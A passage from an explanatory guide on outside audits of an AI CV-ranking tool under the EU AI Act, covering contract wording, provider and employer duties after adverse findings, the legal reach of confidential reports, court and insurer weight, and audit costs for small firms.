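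A system that is low-risk in the legal sense can still make expensive mistakes. If the same company let AI set all its prices, an error could cost millions even though the system would still not be high-risk, and an outside audit might pay for itself. The company should also repeat the first question whenever the use changes, because a forecasting tool is no longer low-risk once it starts recommending which warehouse workers to dismiss.

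### What to settle in the contract

Once the scope document sets out what the auditor will examine, the contract has to ensure that the auditor can examine it and report the result.

| Subject | Wording that causes trouble | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The client will provide relevant information | The contract lists the versions, data, logs and staff, and the auditor reports any refusal |
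| Findings | The client approves the final report | The client may correct factual errors and add a reply, but the auditor decides what the report concludes |
| Publication | Confidential unless the client agrees | The auditor may publish the question, limits and result after 30 days, whatever the result |
| Payment | The last instalment is due when the client accepts the report | A fixed fee, due even if the client ends the audit early |
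| Follow-up | The client will consider the recommendations | A named manager repairs each serious fault by an agreed date, and the auditor retests it |

The client needs some protection too. It can have confidential details removed, as long as the auditor may say where a removal affects the conclusion. The 30 days give the client time to fix a fault before the public hears of it, but the contract should not let the client extend this period indefinitely.

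An employer that hires the auditor still needs the provider's cooperation, so it should negotiate audit rights into the purchase contract before signing, when it has the most bargaining power. The provider may in turn need access from the company that supplies its language model. Article 25 allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms, available for free, for agreements between providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers. These could help a small provider that is unlikely to be able to negotiate its own terms.

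### What an adverse finding triggers

A provider may have to act on an auditor's report even though it is not a legal ruling. Article 20 applies as soon as a provider has "reason to consider" that its high-risk system breaches the Act, and a credible audit finding can supply that reason. The provider must then immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform the customers concerned.

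If the fault poses an unreasonable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the market surveillance authority. An employer that has reason to suspect such a risk in normal use must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. The employer should therefore know before the audit how it would handle 2,500 applications a month without a ranking.

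If harm has already happened, the provider may also have to report it. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident, such as a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, as soon as it establishes a link with the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but two days for a widespread infringement (broadly, one that harms people in several member states). An employer that identifies the incident first must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

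Consider three findings about the CV tool:

- The documentation lacks two signed test reports. The provider must correct this, but it need not file an incident report.
- The tool undervalues foreign qualifications in tests, and no employer has used that version yet. The provider must repair it and may have to inform the authority.
- The tool has kept qualified applicants from interviews because of their ethnic origin. This is probably a serious incident, and both companies have to act.

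The provider should save a copy of the faulty version and its records before starting the repair. Under Article 73, the provider must not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes without first informing the authorities.

For the CV tool, these duties will begin with the other high-risk rules in December 2027, unless the provider sold it before then and has not changed its design since. Discrimination and data protection law already apply.

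### Who can see a confidential report

A confidentiality clause binds the auditor and the client but not the authorities. Under Article 21, an authority that gives reasons can require the provider to hand over all the information needed to demonstrate conformity, though the authority must then protect trade secrets. A provider that handed over a favourable internal review but withheld a critical outside audit would take a considerable risk, because the maximum fine for misleading the authorities is €7.5 million or 1% of annual turnover, according to Agent Liability EU's guide to Article 99. The lower figure applies to small companies, so a provider with a turnover of €5 million would face a fine of up to €50,000.

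Some companies commission audits through outside lawyers, hoping to keep the report out of court. This protection varies between countries, and a company that has to keep the report secret can't use it to reassure customers.

Skipping an audit protects a provider less than it seems to. A company without an audit report has no awkward findings to disclose, which is a real deterrent to auditing and might lead a cautious lawyer to conclude that it is safer not to. But complaints and press reports can also give a provider "reason to consider" that its tool breaches the Act, and an applicant can sue for discrimination that nobody intended. A company that has audited its tool can at least limit the harm.

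### Whether buyers, insurers and courts give audits weight

Buyers seem to care most. Mills reports that purchase contracts increasingly require suppliers to guarantee that their AI complies with the Act. KPMG, which has an interest in selling such work, says that investors and business partners now examine how a company governs its AI, and that certification can reduce their uncertainty. A guarantee from a forty-person company is worth only what the company or its insurer can pay, so the employer has reason to want test results too.

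Some insurers consider assurance when they decide on cover, but a company can't work out from this how much an audit would save it. Before paying for one, it should ask its own insurer whether a particular report would change the premium, the excess or the exclusions. If the insurer promises only to "take it into account", the company should count the saving as zero.

Courts are likely to look at what the auditor tested. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, a rejected applicant for a software job in Germany, had no right to see the employer's file on the successful candidate. But it also held that a judge could treat a complete refusal to give information as one sign of discrimination. Once the facts suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. An audit that compared similar applicants for the same jobs could help the employer prove this,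 but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help very little because it contains no such comparison.

An injured person cannot always get compensation from the certifier either. In a 2017 case about the PIP breast implants, the Court of Justice decided that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, though it must act on signs that a device may not comply. Whether a patient can claim damages from the notified body depends on national law.

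When an authority sets a fine, Article 99 requires it to consider whether the company was negligent, what it did to reduce the harm and whether it reported the breach itself. An audit followed by a prompt repair should help the company on all three, but if the company ignored the findings, the audit would show that it knew about the problem.

### The burden on small firms

Industry groups argue that companies already spend too much on checking. The German AI Association, KIBV (2026), quotes a mid-sized industrial company that spent heavily on staff and consultants "without any of this generating real value for the product". DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, puts the cost of the Act for a small or medium-sized provider at up to €319,000 initially, plus up to €150,000 a year. With certification and staff included, it puts the initial cost at €600,000.

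Its director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), describes in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, looked at what the AI Act would require, and abandoned the project.

The large totals need careful reading. According to Bonefeld-Dahl's footnote, the €600,000 includes €300,000 of annual operating costs, so it does not seem to be a purely initial cost. Part of the other figure is probably the cost of a new quality management system. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's study, estimates this cost at €193,000 to €330,000 plus €71,400 a year, but only for a company that has no such system. All these figures are for meeting the law's own requirements. They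 are a reason to keep a voluntary audit small, since the same few people have to do both jobs, but they do not show that the audit would be a waste.

The calculation above partly supports the argument that audits divert effort from repairs. Of the €390,000 expected loss remaining after the internal review, €90,000 comes from faults that the reviewers found but the company did not fix. If €60,000 of engineering time could fix them all, the company would gain more from that than from an outside audit at a correlation of 0.5, which is worth €72,000. But the other €300,000 comes from faults that nobody has found, so engineers cannot work on them. A small provider should fix its known serious faults first and then hire the auditor.

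Customers can still overburden a provider with voluntary audits. If ten employers each demanded their own 20-day audit every year, the provider's engineers would have to support 200 days of auditing a year. The employers could instead accept one shared audit of the tool, provided it covers the version they use and applicants like theirs. They could then spend their own money on checking how their recruiters use the ranking.
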